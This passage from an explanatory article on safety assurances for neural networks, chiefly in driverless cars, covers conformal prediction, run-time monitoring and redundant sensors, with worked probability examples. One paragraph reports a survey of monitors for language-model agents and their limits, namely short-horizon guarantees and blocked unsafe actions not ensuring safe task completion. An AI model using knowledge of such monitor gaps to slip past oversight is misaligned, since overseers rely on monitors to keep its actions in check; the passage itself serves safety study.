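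Replacing the network with ordinary verified code would avoid some of these difficulties, but it's unlikely to work for recognition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that a physicist could typically program a method they had discovered for steering a rocket, but not the method they use to recognise their mother. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

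### Guarantees for systems too large to verify

Other methods provide weaker assurances for networks that no verifier can handle, including vision-language models.

| Method | What it assures | A failure it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | The reported set of answers includes the right one in, say, 95% of cases | All the errors occur at dusk |
| Run-time monitoring | The system notices when a measured condition leaves the approved range | The network fails within the range |
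| Redundant sensors | All sensors rarely fail at once, if their failures are independent | Fog affects every sensor |

Conformal prediction turns a network's single answer into a set of answers. Suppose developers have 999 labelled pictures that the network did not train on. For each picture, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the right answer. They take the 950th smallest of these numbers as a threshold. For a new picture, the system reports every answer for which 1 minus the network's probability is no higher than the threshold. If the new picture comes from the same population as the 999, the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

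The method doesn't require knowing the network's internal calculations, so it would work with a vision-language model that chooses among fixed options and reports a probability for each. A large set is also a sign that the model is unsure. But the 95 per cent is an average over pictures. If one picture in twenty shows a scene at dusk, the method could miss the right answer on all of those and still meet the guarantee. Developers can include randomly brightened copies in the 999 pictures, but the guarantee then covers the average brightness shift, not the worst one.

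Dalrymple and colleagues want driverless cars to have run-time monitors, which check during operation whether the assumptions of the world model still hold and, if not, take backup action in advance. A simple camera monitor could compare the current exposure with the range that engineers have covered with tests or proofs.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on agents built from language models, finds that run-time monitoring is the most mature approach in that field and the only one with demonstrated use in production. A monitor's guarantees cover only the next step or a short period. In one study, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the agent completing its task safely. Driving has a similar difficulty, because if a monitor switches off the driving system in glare, someone still has to control the moving car.

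For a small network, a monitor could try to prove that the network's output for the current picture is stable under small brightness shifts. But successful brightness proofs in the Airbus study took over a minute on average, and at that speed the proof would come far too late.

Redundant sensors help most when they fail for different reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two sensors that each miss one object in 1,000 would both miss the same object once in a million cases if their failures were independent.

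Shared causes of failure can make this calculation wrong. Suppose there is fog 1 per cent of the time, and each sensor misses 10 per cent of objects in fog and none in clear air. Each sensor then misses one object in 1,000 overall. But even if their failures within the fog are independent, both miss the same object once in 10,000 cases, which is 100 times the rate the simple rule gives. Two cameras pointing the same way are exposed to the same glare. A lidar, which measures distances with its own laser pulses, depends much less on daylight, but fog scatters its light too.
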